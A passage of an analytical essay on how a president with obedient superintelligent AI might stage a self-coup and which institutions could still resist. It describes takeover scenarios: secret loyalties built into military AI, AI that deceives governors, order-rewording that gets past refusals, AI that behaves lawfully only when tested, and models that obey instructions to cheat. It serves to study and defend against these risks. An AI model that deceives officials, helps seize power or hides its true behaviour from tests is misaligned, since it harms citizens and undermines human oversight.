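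In a conversation with Rozenshtein, Jack Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent enough to build such an oracle within three to five years. He also asked how a model could learn a president's wishes when the president kept changing them. He cited a second military strike on a suspected drug boat, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein conceded that the oracle would be least useful for such prominent decisions, because the president's own staff already handle them. He argued that it only had to represent the president better than a long chain of human subordinates does, and that even a 10% stronger executive would be very important. Goldsmith found this modest version much more convincing, and even an oracle this limited would matter for a self-coup.

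Rozenshtein suggests that bureaucratic slowness may protect people from tyranny. An official who dislikes an order can ask for it in writing, send it to the lawyers or claim not to have understood it. The officers who held up the helicopters in Seoul for 40 minutes gave legislators time to reach their chamber. An oracle would take away some of these excuses, since it could immediately explain to an official what the president meant and record that it had done so. The official could still refuse openly, but doing so takes more courage than stalling.

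### DiNapoli's Presidential Model

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein and argues that a president would gain more power by bringing information up to a single model in the Oval Office than by sending presidential preferences down to every agency. His "Presidential Model" would have separate AI agents for subjects such as defence and the Treasury, each using classified and unclassified data. The president would consult it as John F. Kennedy consulted his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. DiNapoli considers such a model inevitable because company chiefs and the president's subordinates already use AI to make decisions.

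He also finds few legal limits on a president's use of the model. Most restrictions on AI in the US government come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still forbid unreasonable searches, and the Presidential Records Act of 1978 would probably cover some of the president's prompts and the model's answers. Congress could make funding for the model conditional on full logs. It is less clear whether a president could let the model make decisions that the Constitution assigns to the president, or replace Cabinet members with it.

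Rozenshtein's oracle would reduce the discretion of officials who carry out policy, while DiNapoli's model would reduce the president's need for senior advisers. Advisers matter in a self-coup because they hear of plans early and can object, resign or warn somebody. A president who planned alone with a machine would not have to tell them until much later. The machine might also give worse advice. DiNapoli warns that a model that tends to flatter could create an echo chamber around the president.

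DiNapoli is probably right that his version will come first, since it needs only one user and does not require three million people to change how they work. But it would not solve Truman's problem, because a president who knew everything that happened in the Treasury would still need its officials to act. The two systems would be much more dangerous together, because the president could both spot resistance and make it harder.

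### How the US government uses AI today

The US government is still far from replacing its officials with AI. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, published an inventory on 14 April 2026 that lists 3,611 federal uses of AI for 2025. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, about half. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still in a pilot or an earlier stage. Reported growth since 2024 ranges from 69% to 105% because reports use different totals for that year.

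Most of the common uses help officials summarise documents, find patterns in data, make predictions and run chatbots. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. Government Executive found that the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, including a tool that summarises patients' clinical data and a voice system for its call centres.

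A few uses look more like an early version of Rozenshtein's oracle. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes two tools that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, uses to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's executive orders against diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, suggested using AI to keep the government's work consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent". An elected president is entitled to have lawful policies carried out, and checking a grant against an order is far from a self-coup, but the same kind of tool could check compliance with an unlawful order just as quickly.

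Officials may also lose control of decisions without anybody intending it. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human involved in the work AI does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). In August, the government's personnel office had advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably did not need the extra safeguards for high-impact uses (FedScoop, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). A person would still make the job offer, but might see only the applicants whom the software ranked highly.

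The inventory is a poor guide to how far the US government could go in replacing people with AI. Agencies write their own entries, which are typically a sentence long, according to Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify that they use common commercial products without listing every use. Most importantly, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. The inventory is reasonable evidence that civilian officials still do most of the government's work, but it does not cover soldiers and spies, whose refusal a president planning a self-coup would have most reason to fear.

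### Time to build robots, and rival AIs

Machines will probably replace office workers well before they replace soldiers. Software can spread through an agency in months, but robots need factories, materials and testing. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that humanoid robots cost roughly $18 an hour to own and run. Mass production could bring this below $1. Even then, a robot army would take years to build at present speeds, and legislators would see it in the budget. Davidson told Filan that an automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems, which would be hard to bring under one person's control.

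The delay is a good reason to doubt that a president could seize power with machines alone soon after getting a superintelligence, but it is a weaker reason if the president needs only a few machines. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 because the rest of the army did not intervene. A small automated force might do the same if human soldiers stayed in their barracks, though soldiers might be quicker to fire on robots than on each other. The report also describes a leader who uses AI to design and build weapons quickly and in secret, though Davidson admits that this depends much more on what a superintelligence can achieve.

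Even before robots are available, a leader could use AI that does only office work for executive aggrandizement. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they have too few staff. With enough copies of an AI system, a government could audit every opposition donor while leaving its own supporters alone, without needing any soldiers.

Rival AIs would help the leader's opponents if they were nearly as good as the leader's own. Davidson and colleagues give two reasons to expect that they would be. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, so followers need less of it to catch up, and more groups train advanced models than before 2020. But a small lead could become a large one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months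 after AI takes over all AI research. A rival four months behind would then effectively be three years behind.

Rivals with their own AI weaken exclusive access much more than singular loyalty. An opposition party with an equally good AI could get excellent legal advice and expose false claims. But it could not install its AI in the army's robots, because the government controls them, and its AI would have no legal authority to collect taxes or release prisoners.

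### The leader's motives and the project head

Many leaders would not seize power even if it were easy. George Washington gave up the presidency after two terms, although no law required him to, and nearly all his successors followed his example until the two-term limit became law. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would try.

If only one leader in 20 would use loyal machines to seize power, the chance of getting at least one such leader in ten successive leaders would still be about 40%. A trustworthy president who had the machines built for good reasons would leave them to every later president. Some leaders might seize power out of fear, for example that their opponents would misuse the machines after the next election. Others might consider a self-coup only after noticing how easy it had become.

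The head of the AI project might be a greater danger than the president. In one of the report's scenarios, the US government puts a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a national project to build a superintelligence. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and has it build secret loyalty to him into the systems the armed forces will use. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

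A project head or company chief would have access to the strongest AI before anyone else, while a president would have to demand it. But any secret loyalty they built into the AI would have to survive every test, and an engineer might still find it years later in a stored copy of the model. A president can ask for loyalty in public and claim a legal right to it. Davidson told Filan there were considerations on both sides. He put the risk of anyone using AI to stage a coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up".

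If the state owns the superintelligence, the two dangers are closely connected. A president who wanted a loyal machine could not inspect millions of lines of software and would have to trust the project head and the engineers to build one. The president would then need their cooperation, and they could refuse, tell Congress, or make the machine loyal to someone else. In the toy model, the machines would replace three groups but add the engineers as a new one. If the engineers also had an independent 70% chance of helping, the self-coup would need three groups and would succeed about 34% of the time, double the original figure but well below 49%.

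That protection would shrink as AI took over the engineering. Eventually the president might need only the person who keeps the access list, or nobody if the president kept the list.

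## Whether legislatures, courts, elections and foreign governments could still stop the executive

A president with an obedient superintelligence could use it to replace soldiers and officials, but not senators, judges, voters or foreign governments. They are outside the executive branch, so a president who wanted to be free of them would have to defeat or ignore them. But most of them depend on the executive branch to carry out their decisions. A court needs somebody to enforce its orders, and a legislature that cuts off money needs somebody in the treasury to stop paying.

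### Legislatures: money, impeachment and a place to meet

The US Constitution forbids the treasury to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. A statute makes deliberate violations a crime, though prosecutors have apparently never used it against anyone. Withholding money works mainly because unpaid people eventually stop working. The government shutdown that began in December 2018 ended after 35 days, the same day a shortage of air traffic controllers stopped flights into New York's LaGuardia airport. A superintelligence needs electricity and replacement chips rather than wages, but a government could stockpile chips and would probably keep the power on longer than controllers will work without pay.

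Removing a president through impeachment requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The House of Representatives has impeached three presidents, one of them twice, and the Senate has never convicted one. Andrew Johnson survived by one vote in 1868. In 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Donald Trump, ten fewer than necessary. If all 100 senators vote, a president needs only 34 of them to stay in office, whereas a prime minister facing a confidence vote needs about half the chamber. A president could use a superintelligence to work out what each of those 34 senators wanted, perhaps a naval contract for their state or help against a primary rival, and much of what the president then offered them would be legal.

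Congress also needs evidence before it can impeach anyone. Rozenshtein describes the use of AI in national security as a "double black box", a phrase he borrows from the law professor Ashley Deeks. The inner box is the AI, whose reasoning even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is official secrecy, which hides the operation from Congress and the courts. A legislature with its own AI could make better sense of the documents it received, but it would still depend on the executive to hand them over. If an official defied a congressional subpoena, the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

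A legislature must also be able to meet. South Korea's National Assembly ended martial law in 2024 because enough members reached the chamber. Each house of Congress needs a majority of its members present to do business. The Capitol Police answer to Congress, but they have only about 2,000 officers and could not hold the building against an army. A president with a superintelligence might not need an army, because the system could locate all 535 members, then ground their flights and cut off their phones within minutes. A legislature that could lawfully meet anywhere, and vote using a system the executive did not run, would be much harder to shut down.

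### Courts: judgment without force

Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 78*, published in May 1788, that the courts were the weakest branch of government. The executive "holds the sword" and the legislature controls the money, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depends on the executive even to carry out its rulings. Hamilton thought permanent tenure would give the courts the protection they needed from the other two branches. Tenure stops a president from dismissing a judge who rules against the government, but it does not make anyone obey the ruling.

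When the US government disobeys an injunction, a court can hold an agency or official in contempt. Civil contempt uses fines or jail to force compliance, while criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. The US Marshals, who carry out these sanctions, are part of the Justice Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025). A statute requires the marshals to execute all lawful court orders, and presidents have not historically told them to do otherwise. A president can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt. According to NBC San Diego, courts cannot hold the president in contempt because injunctions against the government do not bind the president personally.

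Judges rarely impose fines or prison for contempt. In 2018, the law professor Nicholas Parrillo surveyed contempt cases against the federal government and found that higher courts often blocked the penalties that judges did impose. According to Axios' *How judges can hold Trump admin accountable for defying court orders* (2025), he thought contempt findings still deterred officials because they were shameful. There is little precedent to show what happens if officials no longer feel that shame.

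A dispute over deportation flights shows how slowly courts can enforce their orders against the executive. On 15 March 2025, Judge James Boasberg barred the government from transferring groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, but the government transferred some of them anyway. The Supreme Court later vacated his order on procedural grounds. Boasberg still found probable cause for criminal contempt, because people must obey an order until a court reverses it. In April 2026, a divided appeals panel told him to end what it called an "intrusive" investigation, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court orders judge to end contempt investigation of deportation flights* (2026). When the full appeals court reheard the matter that September, eighteen months after the flights, lawyers were still arguing about whether the judge could ask who was responsible. The court seemed sceptical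 of the government's case, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation* (2026).

In the other dispute, Judge Stephanie Gallagher, a Trump appointee, held the government in contempt for deporting a 19-year-old asylum seeker in violation of three court orders. *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* (Lotz, 2026) reports that officials blamed "communication errors" and had learned of the deportation from an email from the asylum seekers' lawyers. If that explanation is right, AI could help the courts, because a system that checked every deportation against every court order would have caught the mistake. But if the president told it to ignore the orders, it could carry out forbidden deportations just as reliably.

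Courts may have more power than Hamilton's description suggests. Noll (2025), in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, points out that judges can fine officials personally, remove their legal immunity and impose professional sanctions. If the marshals refused to make an arrest, a court could appoint its own deputies. The ABA Journal's *Could courts run out of options if federal officials defy court orders?* reports an argument by the law professors Trevor Morrison and Richard Pildes that a president who keeps defying the courts needs more and more officials to break the law, possibly including the marshals.

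A superintelligence would remove much of this protection, because a judge cannot jail, fine or embarrass a machine. If a president gave it an illegal order directly, the court might have no official to punish. The court could still order a company or its engineers to stop running the machine, and a private company with assets to lose would probably take that seriously. But if the machine ran in a military data centre, a court-appointed deputy would have a much harder time getting in to enforce the order.

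### Criminal immunity after Trump v. United States

Fear of prison after leaving office might also restrain a president. Six Supreme Court justices weakened that restraint in *Trump v. United States* (2024) by dividing a president's acts into three groups.

- A former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone.
- For other official acts, the immunity is presumptive. Prosecutors must show that the charge would not intrude on the executive branch's authority and functions.
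- There is no immunity for unofficial acts.

In Trump v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts may not ask about a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official, and that an act does not become unofficial merely because it allegedly broke a general law. The Court gave Trump absolute immunity for his discussions with Justice Department officials after the 2020 election, even if the investigations he wanted were shams. It left most of the other allegations to the trial court.

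By this reasoning, a president who told a superintelligence to open criminal investigations into every major donor to the other party would probably be immune, because deciding whom to investigate is an executive power. It is less clear whether the immunity would cover an order for military robots to surround the legislature. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the immunity would protect a president who organised a military coup to stay in office. The majority did not accept her description of its ruling but did not rule out that result.

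The Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. United States does not protect the people who carry out a president's orders. A colonel who arrested senators could go to prison unless the president pardoned him, which gives him a selfish reason to refuse. If a machine made the arrests, there might be nobody left to prosecute. The Court also barred prosecutors from using the private records of a president or the president's advisers to examine immune conduct at trial. A superintelligence's log of the orders it received might be the best evidence of a self-coup, but it is unclear whether a jury could see it.

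A leader who expects to go to prison after leaving office has a strong reason not to leave. Immunity weakens that reason, which may benefit democracy. It does not prevent impeachment or an injunction.

### Elections and the power to persuade

US presidents do not run the elections that could remove them. States and thousands of local offices keep the voter rolls and count the ballots, and a president's term ends at noon on 20 January whether or not the president accepts the result. In many other countries, a national electoral commission runs elections, and a single commission is easier to capture. Davidson and colleagues warn that replacing electoral commission staff with AI loyal to the head of state would be especially dangerous.

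How well a term limit constrains a president depends on how hard it is to change. To abolish the American limit, a president would need the votes of two thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. To ignore it, a president would need election officials to put an ineligible candidate on the ballot and judges to let them. Both are possible, but the president would need help in dozens of states at once.

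A president with a machine that is very good at changing people's minds might find it easier to win elections lawfully. The best evidence comes from two large studies published in December 2025. In one, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

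In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made little difference. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

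These results bear on Rozenshtein's scenario in which a White House AI responds to a scandal by sending every citizen a different story. A worried parent in Ohio reads that the investigation threatens police funding, while the law student next door reads that it violates due process. US law would do little to stop this, because the First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech. But if Hackenburg and colleagues are right, the tailoring matters less than Rozenshtein suggests, and an AI that sent everyone the same many plausible claims might be nearly as persuasive.

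The number of votes a chatbot could change depends mostly on how many people would listen to it. Suppose it talks to one voter in ten and persuades three of every hundred of them to switch sides. Then 0.3% of all voters switch, and the margin changes by 0.6 percentage points because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Trump won Pennsylvania by 1.7 points in 2024, so a change of that size would not have reversed the result. If the chatbot reached a third of voters and persuaded them at the same rate, the margin would change by 2 points, which would have been enough.

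The participants in the experiments had agreed to take part, but most real voters would close the chat window. A president who could secretly adjust an AI assistant that people already used for recipes and homework would avoid this problem. The experiments also used models much weaker than a superintelligence, so they are poor evidence of how persuasive one could be. But unless the president had exclusive access to the best models, the opposition would have persuasive AI too, and the two campaigns would partly cancel out.

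### States, the press and the public

American states have some force of their own. Most of the country's police officers work for states and cities, and governors command the National Guard until the president calls it into federal service. States can also refuse to help the federal government, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme. State cooperation is valuable to a president because there are far fewer federal officers to do the same work, but it would be less valuable if the president had machines to do it.

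US states have much less power over federal revenue, because the federal government taxes people directly. German states have more, since their tax offices collect most of the country's largest taxes, including those that go to the federal government. A chancellor who lost the cooperation of those offices would soon be short of money, unless a superintelligence could take over their work.

The press can use publicity against a president, though it has no force or money to withhold. In Peru, Montesinos paid heavily to control that publicity. Reporters also need sources, and if machines replaced officials, fewer officials would know what the president had ordered. If the government could produce convincing forgeries, a genuine leak would also be easier to dismiss as a fake.

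Protesters have the most to withhold, because a modern government depends on their work and taxes. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns against governments and foreign occupiers from 1900 to 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They attributed this partly to large peaceful crowds persuading soldiers and police officers to change sides. A crowd cannot persuade a robot that obeys only the president, though it might persuade the engineers who maintain it.

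Taxpayers could lose their influence too. Countries that depend on oil revenue often have less accountable governments, because the state does not rely on its citizens for money. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect if governments can tax AI projects instead of people. More than four fifths of US federal revenue now comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. If most of it came from three or four AI companies, a general strike would do the president little harm, but the heads of those companies would gain a lot of influence. Though unelected, they might resist a president whom the public could no longer resist.

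### Foreign governments

Foreign governments pushed Fujimori into holding elections for a new congress because Peru badly needed their loans. The United States borrows in its own currency, has the world's largest economy, and supplies much of the technology its allies depend on. If it also had the only superintelligence, an ally that imposed sanctions might lose access to the system it used to run its hospitals and defend its networks. The ally's government would probably protest, then wait for another country to act first.

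Other countries would still control some supplies the leading AI power needed. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese one, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Cutting off these supplies would hurt, but slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working for years. A leader who expected an embargo could also stockpile chips.

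Davidson and colleagues also suggest that a country with superintelligence could come to dominate all the others by stopping them from building powerful AI, inventing weapons that changed the military balance, or growing its economy much faster. Foreign governments would then have a strong reason to object to a self-coup early, while they still could. A rival power with a comparable system would be harder to intimidate, but it might prefer a weakened or isolated America to a democratic one. Its threats could even help the president, who could use them to portray opponents as disloyal.

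Outside pressure would work much better on a country that rented its superintelligence from abroad. If a prime minister used one hosted in American data centres to close parliament, the company running it or the US government could switch it off the same day. This gives smaller countries some protection against their own leaders, but it also makes them depend on the good intentions of the US government.

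### Sudden seizure and gradual takeover

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that the way democracies decline had changed since the Cold War. Military coups, self-coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common. Executive aggrandizement and subtler ways of manipulating elections, such as keeping opponents off the ballot or restricting their access to the media, had become more common. This was partly because leaders had adapted to foreign governments that punished open seizures of power. Bermeo saw some good news in the change, because an eroded democracy still has institutions that its defenders can use to repair it.

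In a sudden seizure, the legislature is the first target, and it may have only hours to respond. The courts need longer. When Boris Johnson suspended parliament in 2019, the court ruling came two weeks later, which may be too late if a leader does not intend to obey it. Foreign pressure takes weeks or months to hurt. The next election could be years away, and the leader may cancel it. State governments and mass protest would probably hold out longest, because an ordinary army cannot occupy fifty state capitals and several hundred cities in one night. An automated army could eventually do so, but a president would first have to build one without being stopped.

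The order is different when a leader takes power gradually. Davidson and colleagues describe a head of state who cites national security to put all advanced AI development under one government agency, and who alone has access to its best systems. The systems' advice on strategy and persuasion helps the leader's party win landslide victories. The leader then monitors the population, prosecutes opponents selectively, and blames a foreign power for a cyberattack that the government carried out. The leader uses the attack to justify emergency powers, and by the time the leader dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone can resist.

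On this route too, the legislature fails first, but its members keep their seats and vote with the leader. The courts weaken next as the leader appoints new judges. Hamilton warned that judges would need unusual courage to defend the constitution against something most of the public wanted. Foreign governments have no obvious moment to react, since each step looks legal. Elections usually remain a check the longest, even when they are unfair. Poland's governing party spent eight years weakening the courts and controlling public television, then lost its majority in October 2023, when about 74% of voters turned out. A very persuasive superintelligence would do the most damage to this last check, because elections could continue on schedule but no longer remove leaders.

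### The case that dispersed institutions would hold

Defenders of American institutions can point out that a president would have to control fifty governors, hundreds of federal judges and thousands of election offices at once, and that they answer to different people. Trump could not get enough state officials to change the results of the 2020 election, even though several who refused were Republicans. A superintelligence would not give a president legal authority over any of these officials. Many would also have capable AI of their own by then, which could help a small county secure its records or a governor's lawyers file a case within minutes.

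This is a good argument that a self-coup would not succeed quickly, especially before a president has many robots. It also helps that a president cannot know how all these people will react. Davidson and colleagues think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. If they are right, even checks that a determined leader could overcome might prevent most attempts.

The argument is weaker if all these institutions depend on the same machine. Davidson and colleagues imagine plotters who hack the AI system that advises an army and use it to tell every officer at once that a coup already has broad support. Governors could be just as vulnerable. Suppose forty of them use the president's superintelligence for advice, and during a self-coup each asks it whether the others intend to resist. If it tells each governor that the other thirty-nine have given in, most of them may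 give in too before calling one another to check.

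## Machines that put the law above the commander

The forty governors would be safer if the president's superintelligence refused to deceive them as part of an illegal seizure of power. Law-following AI is AI designed to refuse orders that break the law, whoever gives them. A president with sole command of such a machine still couldn't use it to carry out a self-coup, provided it worked as intended and nobody could change it.

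### What the machine would refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI doing sensitive government work should be loyal to the person it serves, but only within the law. The paper contrasts such an AI with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever this helps its user and the risk of getting caught is low enough. A henchman may still behave well most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

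In one scenario, set in 2032, President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens but would beat his running mate. Palmer secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate Stephens. AI henchmen would start planning the murder. Law-following agents would refuse, because the order is illegal even if the courts later decide that Palmer is immune from prosecution.

Current models can already read laws and court rulings, so the machine could look up the law and reason about it as a lawyer does. Programmers would not have to translate every statute into code. The article leaves open which laws the machine should follow, but puts constitutional law, the core of criminal law and basic rules about injuring others well ahead of minor regulations.

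A law-following machine differs from one that obeys its user and from one that follows its own ethics. Suppose Congress cuts disability payments and the president orders a superintelligence to apply the cut. An obedient machine would apply it, a machine with strong ethical views might refuse because it considered the cut cruel, and a law-following machine would apply it because Congress had the right to decide. If the president then ordered payments cut only in counties that had voted for the other party, the obedient machine would comply, but the law-following one would refuse.

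O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as the limit because elected legislatures make laws, and courts have accepted procedures for settling what they mean. A company that trains its own values into a machine has neither advantage. They cite the anger at Google in 2024, when its image generator, which was meant to show diverse people, produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943.

### Restoring the refusals of soldiers and officials

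Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and fear of prison, which a machine does not have, gives them a selfish reason to do so. Lawsuits would not replace that deterrent, because officials and governments have broad immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the government to test AI agents before giving them sensitive work and to reject any that do not reliably follow the law, much as it refuses certain jobs to people with criminal records.

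The toy model of five groups gives a rough estimate of how reliable the machines would have to be. Soldiers, police and civil servants each had an independent 70% chance of helping with a self-coup, so all three would help about 34% of the time. Machines that replaced them would protect the country better only if they had less than a 34% chance of obeying the illegal order. If that chance was 10%, and the judges and broadcasters still had a 70% chance each of helping, the self-coup would succeed about 5% of the time, compared with 17% when all five groups were human.

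But a president can reword an order that an AI has refused and give it to a fresh copy, which may have no record of the first request. A general who has refused to arrest the legislature will remember being asked. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting past the AI's refusal, a hundred attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. To guard against this, all the copies would need to share a record of what the president had already asked.

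Officials also do more than refuse orders. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because soldiers and officials spoke up, whereas engineers will build government AI to keep secrets. AI could also act before a court could intervene, and could hide which agency was responsible. Their research agenda includes the open questions of whether engineers could design government AI to obey court orders automatically, answer congressional subpoenas, or report abuses to Congress by itself. Reporting abuses seems especially important for preventing a self-coup, because if a machine refuses an order without telling anyone, the president is free to try someone else.

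### When the law is disputed or the facts are false

The branches of government often disagree about what is legal. If a law-following machine had been ordered to bomb Iran in June 2026, the day after Congress voted to end the war, it would have had to side with either the president or Congress. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the machine predict how a court would rule, leaving out the possibility of bribed judges or a presidential pardon. This would help less with war powers disputes, since many never reach a court.

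A machine that follows the courts could also make some judges too powerful. If one district judge could change the law for every copy of the machine, a single mistaken ruling might stop the government from working. The article suggests giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

A US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The 2026 research agenda lists, among the current strains on the American system, the growing use of these opinions to protect legally doubtful actions. If the machine had to accept the opinions, the president would need only one compliant lawyer to have an unlawful order treated as lawful. If Congress told the machine to ignore them, the president could argue that Congress had interfered with a presidential power, and the Supreme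 Court's reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* might support that argument.

The commander could also lie about the facts. Suppose a president gives the machine forged messages in which twelve senators appear to be helping a foreign power attack the electrical grid, and orders it to arrest them. If the messages were genuine, the arrests might be legal. A superintelligence could probably spot a forgery better than a police officer, but only if it could examine the original records, and the president might control those too. The machine could require stronger proof when a mistake would do more damage, and insist on a judge's warrant before arresting a legislator, but there would be no time to get a warrant before intercepting a missile.

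Harmful but lawful orders are even harder to guard against, because the machine would help with them even if it worked perfectly. A prime minister with a firm majority could ask it to draft a bill lowering the retirement age of judges, as Orbán's party did in Hungary, and plan how to fill the vacancies. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral actions are legal. Their proposal therefore protects a country much better against a self-coup than against executive aggrandizement.

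A successful self-coup can become lawful afterwards. A law-following machine in Peru in April 1992 should have rejected Fujimori's decree dissolving Congress. But Uganda's High Court accepted the new order after Obote seized power in 1966. From then on, a machine that followed the courts would have worked for him.

### An order to secure the ballots

Suppose a US president seems to have lost an election by 9,000 votes in one state, and a recount is due to start on Monday. At 6 p.m. on Saturday the president orders a superintelligence to "secure" 400,000 paper ballots held by the state's largest county by having military robots take them to an army base. The president tells the machine that foreign agents plan to destroy the ballots. In December 2020 somebody drafted a similar order for President Trump, which would have had the defence secretary seize voting machines, but Trump never signed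 it.

If the machine obeys the commander, the robots reach the warehouse by 7 p.m. A court might order the army to return the ballots on Tuesday, but by then nobody outside the executive branch could be sure that they were all there and unaltered, so the recount would be ruined even if the president had changed no votes.

**If the machine obeys the executive's lawyers,** it requests an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel. If the head of the office refuses at 8 p.m., the president could dismiss her and have her replacement sign an approval by 10 p.m. Richard Nixon lost two senior Justice Department officials in one evening in 1973 before a third agreed to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The rule would delay the president by a few hours and leave a signed opinion that its author might later have to defend. This could deter some lawyers, but the president needs only one who will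 sign.

**If the machine obeys the courts,** the result depends on what it does before a court has ruled. If it carries out any order that no judge has yet forbidden, the robots will arrive long before a judge has read the case. If it acts on the ruling it expects, it will probably refuse, because states run elections and hold the ballots. But that ruling is not certain, because the federal statute that makes it a crime to send troops to a place where an election is being held may not cover a warehouse of counted ballots.

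A safer version would require an actual court order before any step that people could not undo. The president's lawyers could ask a judge for one that night, and the state's lawyers could oppose them. Meanwhile, the machine could warn the county about the foreign agents and, with the state's consent, help guard the building. But if the agents were real and burned down the warehouse at midnight, the evidence would be lost partly because the machine had waited. The president might also find a sympathetic judge, though he would still have to persuade someone he could not dismiss.

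### What developers write about seizures of power

Two leading developers already train their models on written rules that bear on a self-coup. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's final authority on how it wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, like a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* calls this treatment of conscientious objection the document's most striking feature. Anthropic also counts an illegitimate seizure of power by people using AI, including its own employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes it can imagine.

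To judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately, Claude is supposed to consider their methods, whether courts, elections and the press can still check them, and how much they rely on secrecy. These criteria go further than the law, so Claude might refuse to plan a lawful purge of judges, even though a machine that only followed the law would help with it. They also require Claude to make a political judgement that many people would not want to leave to a machine.

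OpenAI gives more weight to what people ask for. In October 2026 it reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values. These include human agency and faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ruled out using the models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. A president who used OpenAI's models would have to work within the company's boundaries, but the government could set the boundaries itself if the state owned the machine.

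Neither document guarantees how a model will behave, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had participants tell either a person or a language model how to report results when cheating would pay. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible. Explicitly forbidding cheating in that task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Cheating over small sums is very different from helping with a coup, and newer models may behave better. The experiment is still relevant because it measured whether machines refuse as often as the people they replace.

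Testing for law-following is also difficult in principle. An AI willing to break the law for its user would still obey it in any test it recognised, because breaking it there would gain the user nothing. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical constraints on law-following AI as well as its legal basis.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

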